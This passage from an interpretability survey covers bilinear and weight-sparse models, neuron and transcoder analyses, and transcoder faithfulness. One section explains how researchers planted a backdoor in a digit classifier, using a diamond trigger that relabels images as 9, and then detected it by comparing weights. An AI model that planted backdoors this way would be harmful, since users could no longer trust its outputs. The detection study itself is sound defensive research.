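$$\mathrm{Swish}_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-\beta z}},$$

in which $\beta = 1$ gives SiLU and $\beta = 0$ gives $z/2$, a linear function. SiLU is also close to linear when $z$ is large, so a SwiGLU neuron is already nearly bilinear when its gate is strongly active. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of further training. They then trained it on another 280 million.

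The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text with $\beta$ left at 1, and the gap was still shrinking. A gap of 0.05 means the probability of the correct token was typically about 5% lower. The extra training used about 0.01% as many tokens as TinyLlama's original training. In the workshop paper, setting $\beta$ to 0 immediately worked as well as lowering it gradually. Neither paper tests whether the converted model works in the same way as the original, so the eigenvectors of a converted layer may not explain the SwiGLU layer it came from.

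*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) calls it unconventional to start from a bilinear architecture, and instead calculates polynomials that approximate ordinary MLP layers. No polynomial can match a ReLU layer everywhere, so interpreting the polynomial again means explaining a substitute rather than the layer itself.

### Comparing whole models through their weights

Later work extends the algebra beyond a single layer. A stack of bilinear layers is also a polynomial, but its degree doubles with every layer, so four layers give degree 16. Writing out all the coefficients would take far too much memory. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) train these stacks as ordinary networks and analyse them as a tensor network, which represents the huge table of coefficients through small tables, one per layer. *Bilinear autoencoders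 find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses quadratic features in an autoencoder to find curved structures in a model's activations that single directions would miss.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use the same algebra to compare two models. Comparing their weight matrices entry by entry can fail, because reordering the neurons changes the matrices but not the function. Comparing their outputs can miss behaviour that the test data don't trigger. For two polynomial models $A$ and $B$, the researchers instead calculate

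$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[A(x)\cdot B(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A(x)\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert B(x)\rVert^2}}$$

where the averages are over normally distributed random inputs. For an ordinary network, one would have to estimate these averages by sampling, but for polynomials they follow exactly from the weights. The similarity is 1 only if the two functions are the same up to a positive factor.

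To test the measure, the researchers planted a backdoor in a bilinear network that reads house numbers by adding a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and changing their labels to 9. The diamond then made the network predict 9 in 96% of cases, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. The researchers saved versions of the network from before and after the attack. The table gives the average similarity between versions from the same period minus the average similarity between versions from different periods, so higher numbers mean clearer detection.

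| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Polynomials | 0.24 |
| Polynomials for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |

Outputs on images with the diamond gave the clearest signal, but this test requires knowing the trigger. The polynomial comparison detected a change without any such images and linked it to the digit 9. However, it needed versions from before the attack and didn't identify the diamond. Random inputs are also very unlike photographs, so the measure may count differences that never matter in practice.

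### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025; ICML 2026), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues train transformers whose weights are mostly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Training starts with all the weights in use, and the number kept usually falls to its final value by the halfway point.

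A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. The model therefore can't easily spread a concept over many coordinates or neurons. Sparsity also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, which an ordinary residual stream lacks, because rotating the stream would make many of the zero weights nonzero.

The researchers trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of neurons, attention channels and residual stream coordinates that could perform the task. They fixed everything else at its average value over the training data and required a task loss of at most 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the correct token. They measured the size of a circuit by counting its edges, the nonzero weights between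 its parts.

At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar loss on the training data. Removing only a circuit from the sparse model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

One circuit uses 12 nodes and 9 edges to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that one could have understood the circuit without data from the task.

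Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head compares this average with a threshold. The average falls as the list gets longer, so the circuit should fail on long nested lists. If each open bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 40 tokens average 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens.

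The complete model did fail on them, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than the size of the circuit, because the researchers derived the prediction from the circuit and tested it on a model they hadn't pruned. The ordinary models may have failed because they use the same algorithm, but they could also have trouble with long lists for another reason.

The circuits are less tidy for harder tasks. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the simplified account omits other components with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without examples of the task. In the more complex circuits, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

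With the total number of parameters fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks its circuits and improves its predictions. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, in large part because of the hardware. An H100 GPU can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers, compared with about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit the dense blocks. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but not close it.

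**Linking a sparse model to an ordinary one.** The researchers therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small maps that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. The training loss penalizes inaccurate translations. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of a run that starts in one model and switches to the other partway through.

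In a pair of four-layer models, one sparse and one dense, Gao and colleagues found a channel in the sparse model that encodes the type of quotation mark. They changed its value from "double" to "single" and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar edit made the dense model treat "return True" more like "while True", which is followed by a colon, but the effect was weaker. They call these results preliminary. The edits show that some changes carry over from the sparse model to the dense one, but they don't show that the dense model computes its answers with the sparse model's circuits.

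### Are the small circuits really in the model?

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and reproduced the main result for two pronoun tasks. On a third task, recognising questions, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model.

Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsensical task, outputting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". The model had never learned such a rule, so the pruning method had in effect built one by choosing which nodes to remove.

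Pruning could also change how the model did a real task. Drori used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The unpruned model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. But the circuits from 77 successful pruning runs often used that rule.

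These failures concern the pruning, not sparse training. Drori set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, but thinks that setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful ones. The underlying problem is that the pruning method only tests removing everything outside the circuit at once. Parameter decomposition addresses the same problem with random and worst-case masks.

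Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study when each weight matters rather than looking for circuits. They set one MLP weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes short rules describing those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, they remove the weight only where the rule doesn't apply, and then only where it does.

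For example, suppose removing a weight completely raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping the weight only on tokens where its rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0001, the rule accounts for 90% of the effect. If keeping it only on the other tokens leaves an increase of 0.0009, those tokens account for 10%. A weight counts as interpretable if its rule accounts for at least 75% of the effect, the other tokens account for at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens. The result must also hold reliably on ten new samples of text.

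| Model | Interpretable nonzero weights |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The gap between Drori's two models is the best evidence here that sparse training itself helps, because the models have the same architecture and training text, and the comparison doesn't depend on the pruning method that Drori criticised. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the test. Some of these weights may have a role that the rules can't express, since the rules are based mainly on one token and its neighbours. Even a successful rule only describes when a weight matters, and doesn't explain what the weight does in those cases.

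### The objection that leading models are built differently

The main objection to both approaches is that they explain models nobody uses. Leading models have SwiGLU layers and dense weights, and retraining them in another form would be very expensive.

For bilinear layers, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues reply that the loss in performance seems small, and that such models would be useful for testing interpretability methods even if companies never adopted them. The TinyLlama conversion suggests that retraining from scratch may not be necessary. But these results come from models with at most about a billion parameters, and changing only the MLP layers doesn't make the whole transformer a polynomial. That also requires replacing the softmax in attention, which nobody has tried in the TinyLlama conversion.

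Riggs doubts that companies would use fully polynomial models at the frontier if they scaled much worse, for example by 50%. In that case, Riggs would train smaller models for specific tasks where reliability matters more than general ability, such as driving. Developers would then be choosing a different model for its interpretability rather than trying to explain the leading ones.

Weight-sparse models face a much stronger version of the objection, and Gao and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to train a frontier model this way. They propose building a series of sparse models up to about the level of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, and looking for patterns that also occur in dense models. This will help only if the two kinds of model solve problems in similar ways. The evidence so far is that both kinds predict the same tokens well or badly, and both fail on long nested lists.

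Their other proposal is to link a sparse model to a frontier model on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would take far less work than explaining everything the frontier model does. But the sparse model would be a substitute fitted to the frontier model's activations, so researchers would have to check, as with a transcoder, that it computes its outputs in the same way the frontier model does.

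## The case for using the MLP's own neurons

Most of the methods described so far avoid using an ordinary model's neurons because many researchers consider them too polysemantic. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* calls them "densely entangled and polysemantic" and describes fitting a substitute as the dominant remedy. Arora and colleagues argue instead that neurons seemed less usable than they are because earlier studies measured the wrong vectors and used a noisy method to estimate importance. If they are right, researchers can trace circuits in the original model without training a substitute or dealing with its errors.

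### Neuron activations instead of layer outputs

Earlier circuit studies often compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP layer's output vector. Those coordinates belong to the residual stream, which has no special directions. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the hidden units, before the output matrix mixes them.

They tested both choices on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". The benchmark has four sentence templates, each with 300 pairs of prompts for finding a circuit and 40 pairs for testing it. One prompt in each pair has a singular subject and the other has a plural one.

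To find a circuit, the researchers estimate how much each unit affects the difference between the scores of the two verbs, and keep the $k$ units with the largest effects. They then set all the other units to their average values and run the model. If $m$ is the average score difference, the faithfulness of circuit $C$ is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.6 with the circuit alone, the faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula after averaging only the circuit, and should be close to 0.

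With the same method of estimating effects, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. They were still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features.

### Attribution with RelP

Integrated gradients, the standard way to estimate a unit's effect here, averages gradients at several points between two values of the unit. Arora and colleagues used ten points, so each estimate needed ten backward passes, and gradients in a deep model can be noisy. They replaced this method with relevance patching, which Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced in *RelP* (2025). In that paper's tests, RelP predicted the effect of actually changing a component better than a plain gradient did, particularly for MLP outputs.

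RelP runs the model normally but simplifies it when calculating gradients. It treats the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ in SiLU as constants. A unit with activation $v$ on the original prompt and $v'$ on the paired one gets the score

$$(v-v')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

A gated layer needs one more rule because it multiplies two functions of the same input. Suppose a neuron's gate receives 3 from one coordinate and its other input receives 2 from another. The neuron's activation is $0.953 \times 3 \times 2 \approx 5.7$. Multiplying each coordinate by its gradient gives 5.7 for each, for a total of 11.4, twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradients that pass through the multiplication, so each coordinate gets about 2.9 and the contributions sum to the activation.

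With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This closed the gap with SAE features, and results on Gemma 2 2B and 9B were similar. Neurons also did well when the researchers searched for circuits without the paired prompts, which matters because most behaviours have no obvious counterpart to compare with.

These results show that neurons can be as compact as SAE features, but the benchmark didn't include transcoders, and agreement in number is a simple behaviour. The connections were also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

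### The Dallas question again

Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's study of how a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, using neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found a circuit of 257 neurons, each with a description written by a language model. They picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups Anthropic had found, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

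Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any group except "state" altered the model's top answer in a way that fit the group's label. The best evidence is that adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 questions about different cities.

This account leaves out the remaining 234 neurons in the circuit. Some of the labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". The researchers also removed 12 neurons by hand because these neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions.

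Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automatically groups the neurons in a circuit and describes each group. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) does something similar with GPT-5 mini, and its grouping method works on either neurons or transcoder features.

### Scoring neurons on a standard benchmark

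Circuit size doesn't measure how easy each part is to understand. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Mengyu Ye and colleagues scored neurons with SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. They tested the neurons both unmodified and with only the ten largest activations kept at each token. The table gives some of the scores for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

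| | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | Untrained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Detecting given concepts | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Output variance explained | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The threshold raises the neurons' description score almost to that of the learned features. However, a layer with random weights scores 0.68, so differences on this scale are hard to interpret. The ten neurons may be easy to describe, but they account for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output.

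One of the researchers also rated 50 units of each kind without knowing which kind each one was. The rater found a clear pattern in 27 transcoder features, 18 thresholded neurons, 15 SAE features and 14 neurons without a threshold. Most of the transcoder's lead came from features that respond to something superficial, such as a particular word. For features that represent broader concepts, the counts were nearly equal, ranging from 8 to 11.

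Ye and colleagues then compared the write directions of the transcoder's features with those of the neurons. About 66% of the features had a cosine similarity below 0.3 with every neuron. The researchers couldn't tell from their data whether the transcoder had split the neurons' roles into simpler ones or introduced features that the layer doesn't have.

### Splitting a gated neuron by sign

Shabalin and Piotrowski later studied this question. They treat each gated neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative ones.

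Let $g = W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}\cdot x$ be what the neuron's gate reads and $u = W_{\text{up}}^{(i)}\cdot x$ what its other input reads. The activation is $a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$. When $g$ is large and positive, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ is close to $g$, so

$$a \approx g\,u = \tfrac14\,(u+g)^2 - \tfrac14\,(u-g)^2$$

This is the same identity as for a bilinear neuron. If $u$ is positive, the first square is larger, and the neuron mainly responds to how far the input points along $W_{\text{up}}^{(i)}+W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$. If $u$ is negative, the second square is larger, and the relevant direction is $W_{\text{up}}^{(i)}-W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski derive the two directions from the gradient,

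$$\nabla_x a \approx u\,W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)} + g\,W_{\text{up}}^{(i)},$$

which points along their sum or difference when $g$ and $u$ are similar in size.

If the gate reads the first coordinate and the other input reads the second, the two read directions are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$.

| Input | Activation | Active feature |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 15.7 | positive |
| (4, −4) | −15.7 | negative |
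| (4, 0) | 0 | neither |
| (−4, 4) | −0.3 | almost none |

The positive feature adds the neuron's write direction to the residual stream, and the negative one subtracts it. In the models studied, strong positive and negative activations are about equally common, and nearly all of them occur when the gate is positive. Describing a neuron without separating the two signs could therefore make it look more polysemantic than it is.

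The researchers also apply a threshold, usually keeping the 32, 64 or 128 largest activations in a layer at each token. With both changes, the MLP layer works like a narrow transcoder whose weights come from the original model.

### Neuron features

When Shabalin and Piotrowski traced the same prompts with neurons and with transcoders, many of the parts they found were nearly the same. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely match those of one sign-split neuron, usually with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7. In most transcoders, these features form a separate cluster, but the threshold that separates it from the rest varies between 0.6 and 0.9, so the number of neuron features depends partly on the threshold chosen.

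They looked for neuron features in 13 public transcoders, most of them per-layer, for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table shows some of the results with a threshold of 0.7. An active feature counts once for every token on which it is active.

| Model | Share of all features, second half of layers | Share of active features, first half | Share of active features, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
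| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |

Neuron features are usually a small part of the dictionary, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as other features. This helps reconcile the result with Ye and colleagues' finding that most transcoder features don't match any neuron. In the second half of the layers, neuron features made up 14–59% of active features, and more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. In the first half, they made up 10–46%. The difference between early and late layers varies greatly between transcoders.

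Neuron features also behave like their neurons. If we pick one token where a neuron feature is active and one where it isn't, we can use the neuron's activation to tell which is which in at least 97.7% of cases for a typical feature. But in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the feature is active only about a third as often as the neuron, so it covers only some of the situations in which the neuron responds.

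### Three tests of the other features

The features that don't match a neuron could still be real parts of the computation, spread over several neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this in three ways, mostly on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

Each active transcoder feature adds a rank-one matrix to the transcoder's Jacobian. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the sum of these matrices and the MLP layer's own Jacobian. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, the same for the neuron features alone, and only 0.05 for the remaining features.

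The layer has the same Jacobian however we divide it into parts, so the comparison doesn't favour neurons by definition. Features that combined several neurons correctly would also have raised the score. In late layers, thresholded neurons matched the Jacobian better than the transcoders did, by 0.1 to 0.2. But the researchers didn't test whether the other features predict the effects of larger changes.

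If a feature reflects something in the model, a second transcoder should learn it too. The researchers trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the features whose read and write directions both recurred in the other transcoder with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

| Features in the dictionary | Features that recur | Neuron features | Both |
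|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Even in a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 recurred. The MLP layer has 20,480 neurons after splitting by sign. In most of these transcoders, more than half of the recurring features were neuron features.

JumpReLU transcoders gave a different result. One with 262,000 features had about 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features didn't match any individual neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave these unexplained. The claim in their abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP is too strong.

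A transcoder's read directions are random when training begins. In a TopK transcoder, the read directions of neuron features ended up almost at right angles to where they started, but those of the other features kept a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions. Unrelated directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so much of what the other features read was left over from the random start.

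This result didn't carry over to JumpReLU either, where most of the active features had moved a long way whether or not they matched a neuron. The second and third tests are therefore clearer evidence of a weakness in TopK training than of a limit on transcoders in general.

The researchers also initialized some TopK transcoders with the neurons' read directions. This raised the share of features with a read direction similar to a neuron's from 11% to 92%, and training converged faster. But a close match to a neuron in these transcoders can come from the starting weights, so it is weaker evidence that training discovered the neuron.

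Another experiment suggests that comparing weights can miss some of what a network has learned. The researchers trained ordinary gated MLPs of different sizes to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B. An MLP with as many neurons as the original layer recovered 72.6% of that layer's neurons. An MLP with a quarter as many had close matches for about 9%, but it reproduced the output patterns of another 7% by combining neurons that didn't resemble them. Some transcoder features may combine in the same way.

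### Addition and line breaks

Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for neuron features in two computations that other researchers had already studied. For one of these, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first adds 8 and 6 in base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The addition relies on periodic features, such as one with period 10 that responds alike to 4, 14 and 24.

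Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. In a public transcoder with 131,072 features, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same part of the layer's output, 63 of which had write directions close to those of the neurons. They removed different groups and measured how often the model still added correctly.

| Removed from the layer's output | Accuracy |
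|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 transcoder features | 30.6% |
| The 63 features closest to neurons | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | almost unchanged |

The neurons and the full set of features have similar effects, so both methods find the same mechanism. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 less similar features artefacts of incomplete training, because removing them alone does almost nothing. But removing them along with the other 63 lowers accuracy by 45 points more than removing the 63 alone, so they must matter at least when the 63 are missing.

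Anthropic researchers had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track how many characters have appeared since the start of a line, which helps the model predict when the line will end. For the line-break study, Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of 30 to 80 characters and looked for similar features in Gemma 3 4B. At layer 20, seven of the eight clearest features peaked at the same position in the line as a matching neuron.

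These eight aren't typical of the whole model. Across all layers, only 27 of the 142 features that passed a looser test for a peak were neuron features. That test accepted even broad peaks, so the rest may include features that have little to do with line position.

A third study used neuron circuits to change a model's behaviour. Gemma 3 27B often produces distressed replies when a user repeatedly rejects its answers to impossible puzzles. The researchers traced this behaviour to a set of candidate neurons and had a language model pick 41 that seemed related to emotion. After they reversed and enlarged these neurons' write directions, the share of conversations with high distress scores fell from 66% to 31%. Scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed.

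### Where transcoders do better

In the same experiments, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders have several advantages, including that they reconstruct the layer's output more accurately than thresholded neurons do. In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the strongest neurons gave an FVU above 1, which is worse than always outputting the average.

The researchers then trained a linear map to correct the thresholded output. This lowered the KL divergence of the model's predictions below that of transcoders, although the FVU stayed higher. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter for the model's predictions. But the map was trained to match those predictions, which gives it an advantage over transcoders trained only on a layer's output. The neurons also needed this added training before they worked well as a replacement.

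Google DeepMind's transcoders also produced attribution graphs with higher replacement scores than neurons did when 10 to 100 transcoder features or neurons were active per token, but the researchers' own TopK transcoders did not.

Neurons were also harder to interpret over their full range of activity. In one test, a language model was given ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and had to match a new excerpt to the right unit. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the excerpts also covered weaker ones. The evidence that neurons are interpretable therefore applies mainly to strong activations. It also comes from automated scores, because the researchers did no systematic human evaluation.

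The clearest advantage of transcoders was in recognising two-word phrases such as "social security". For each of 1,500 phrases, the researchers chose the unit in the first six layers that best detected it, then checked whether the text that activated that unit most strongly contained the phrase.

| Model and units | Phrase present |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Google DeepMind's transcoders | 75.6% |
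| Qwen-3 4B, neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen-3 4B, ordinary TopK transcoders | 2.6% |
| Qwen-3 4B, Matryoshka transcoders | 21.7% |

Matryoshka transcoders learn to reconstruct the output both from subsets of their features and from the full set. The large differences between transcoders show that this advantage depends heavily on training. A single neuron can still help detect a phrase without being specific to it. On 113 other classification tasks, the best single neurons outperformed the best single transcoder features on average in every model tested.

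Transcoders can also separate meanings that neurons combine. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had features whose strongest examples contained only "red". One of them wrote in roughly this direction:

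$$0.68\,n_1 + 0.38\,n_2 + 0.15\,n_3 + 0.09\,n_4$$

Here $n_1$ is the write direction of the "red" and "transparent" neuron, $n_2$ is that of the colour neuron, and the other two belong to weakly active neurons. The combination has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for $n_1$ alone. In this case, the transcoder feature combines a few real neurons into a clearer concept. However, the pruned graph from Google DeepMind's transcoder contained only neuron features for this word, and one of them still mixed "red" with "transparent".

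Mixture-of-experts models may need transcoders less because they have so many neurons. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, about half the number of features in a typical transcoder for a model of that size. A transcoder trained on such a layer had close matches for only 25.6% of the neurons. In another mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons passed the phrase test 20.1% of the time, far more often than in the dense models. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders on mixture-of-experts models, although nearly all of their evidence comes from dense models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

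## Does a decomposition compute the output the way the model does?

Two programs can sort a list correctly using different algorithms, and comparing their outputs won't show which algorithm each one uses. An MLP layer and a substitute trained to imitate it can differ in the same way. A decomposition is mechanistically faithful if it matches both the model's output and how the model computes it. The difference matters most on unfamiliar inputs, where people most need explanations. Two mechanisms that agree on all the training data can disagree on these inputs, so an explanation based on the wrong mechanism may fail.

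Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders, they underestimated the risk of a decomposition computing the output differently from the model. An SAE's features may be inconvenient for studying the next computation, but they won't misrepresent it. A transcoder replaces the computation, so it can have interpretable features and low error and still misrepresent how the layer works.

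A per-layer transcoder's computation can differ only so much from the model's, because it has to match the model's output after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same list in memory after every step would probably have to use the same algorithm. But Olah found that a transcoder can still use a different mechanism within a single layer.

### A transcoder that memorises

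Olah's toy layer computes the absolute value of each input coordinate. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate do this exactly:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the same features as the layer's neurons.

Olah then made 5% of the training data consist of one repeated input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The layer stayed the same, and nothing in it treats $p$ as special. But the transcoder gained a feature that responds to $p$ and writes $p$:

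$$p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

The features for the first three coordinates also rotated so that they no longer responded to $p$. This memorising solution is sparser because it needs only one active feature on $p$, while the correct solution needs three. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, memorisation depended on the product of the two.

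A made-up example with three coordinates, none of them negative, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the transcoder has a memorising feature $m$ that writes $(1, 1, 1)$, and a feature $g_1$ that writes $(1, 0, 0)$:

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2), \qquad g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3)$$

Two more features, $g_2$ and $g_3$, do the same as $g_1$ for the other coordinates.

| Input | True output | Transcoder's output | Active features |
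|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0.8, 0) | (0.32, 0.32, 0) | 2 |

If the training data consist mostly of inputs like the first two, the average error will be low, even though the transcoder outputs less than half the correct value on the third.

Olah measures memorisation by scoring the vector a feature writes when the input is $p$. The score is the vector's length along the direction of $p$ minus its largest coordinate, or zero if that is negative. The feature $m$ writes $(1,1,1)$, which has length 1.73 along $p$ and a largest coordinate of 1, so it scores 0.73. A feature that writes $(1,0,0)$ scores zero.

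Language models memorise some text, and a faithful transcoder should have features for that text. We know that the layer in the toy model memorised nothing, but in a real model a memorising feature could come from either the model or the transcoder, and we can't determine which from the output error.

### Matching the Jacobian

The layer and the memorising transcoder agree on $p$, but they respond differently to small changes. In the layer, a slightly larger $x_1$ raises only $y_1$. In the three-coordinate example, only $m$ is active on $p$, so a larger $x_1$ raises all three outputs. The two Jacobians at $p$ are

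$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Olah proposes adding the sum of the squared differences between the entries to the training loss. Here that sum is 6. Calculating every entry for a real layer would be very expensive, but we can estimate the sum with random vectors $v$:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}v-J_{\text{TC}}v\rVert^2$$

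This holds if the entries of $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Backpropagation can compute the two products cheaply.

The Jacobian is a sensible target because it describes the weights without depending on arbitrary choices of neuron order or scale. In a ReLU layer, it is the sum of $w_i r_i^{\top}$ over the active neurons, where $r_i$ and $w_i$ are neuron $i$'s input and output weight vectors. Reordering the neurons doesn't change this sum, nor does doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights. Jacobians across many inputs also show which neurons are active together.

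In the experiment with the repeated input, the extra loss removed the memorising feature. The features for the three repeated coordinates were still slightly rotated, so they matched the true mechanism closely but not exactly.

A transcoder could also satisfy this loss in the wrong way, by using features with large weights and very negative biases. Such a feature is barely active, so it adds little to an ordinary sparsity penalty, but it can have a large effect on the Jacobian. This is less of a problem with the tanh penalty used for CLTs, because that penalty is closer to counting active features.

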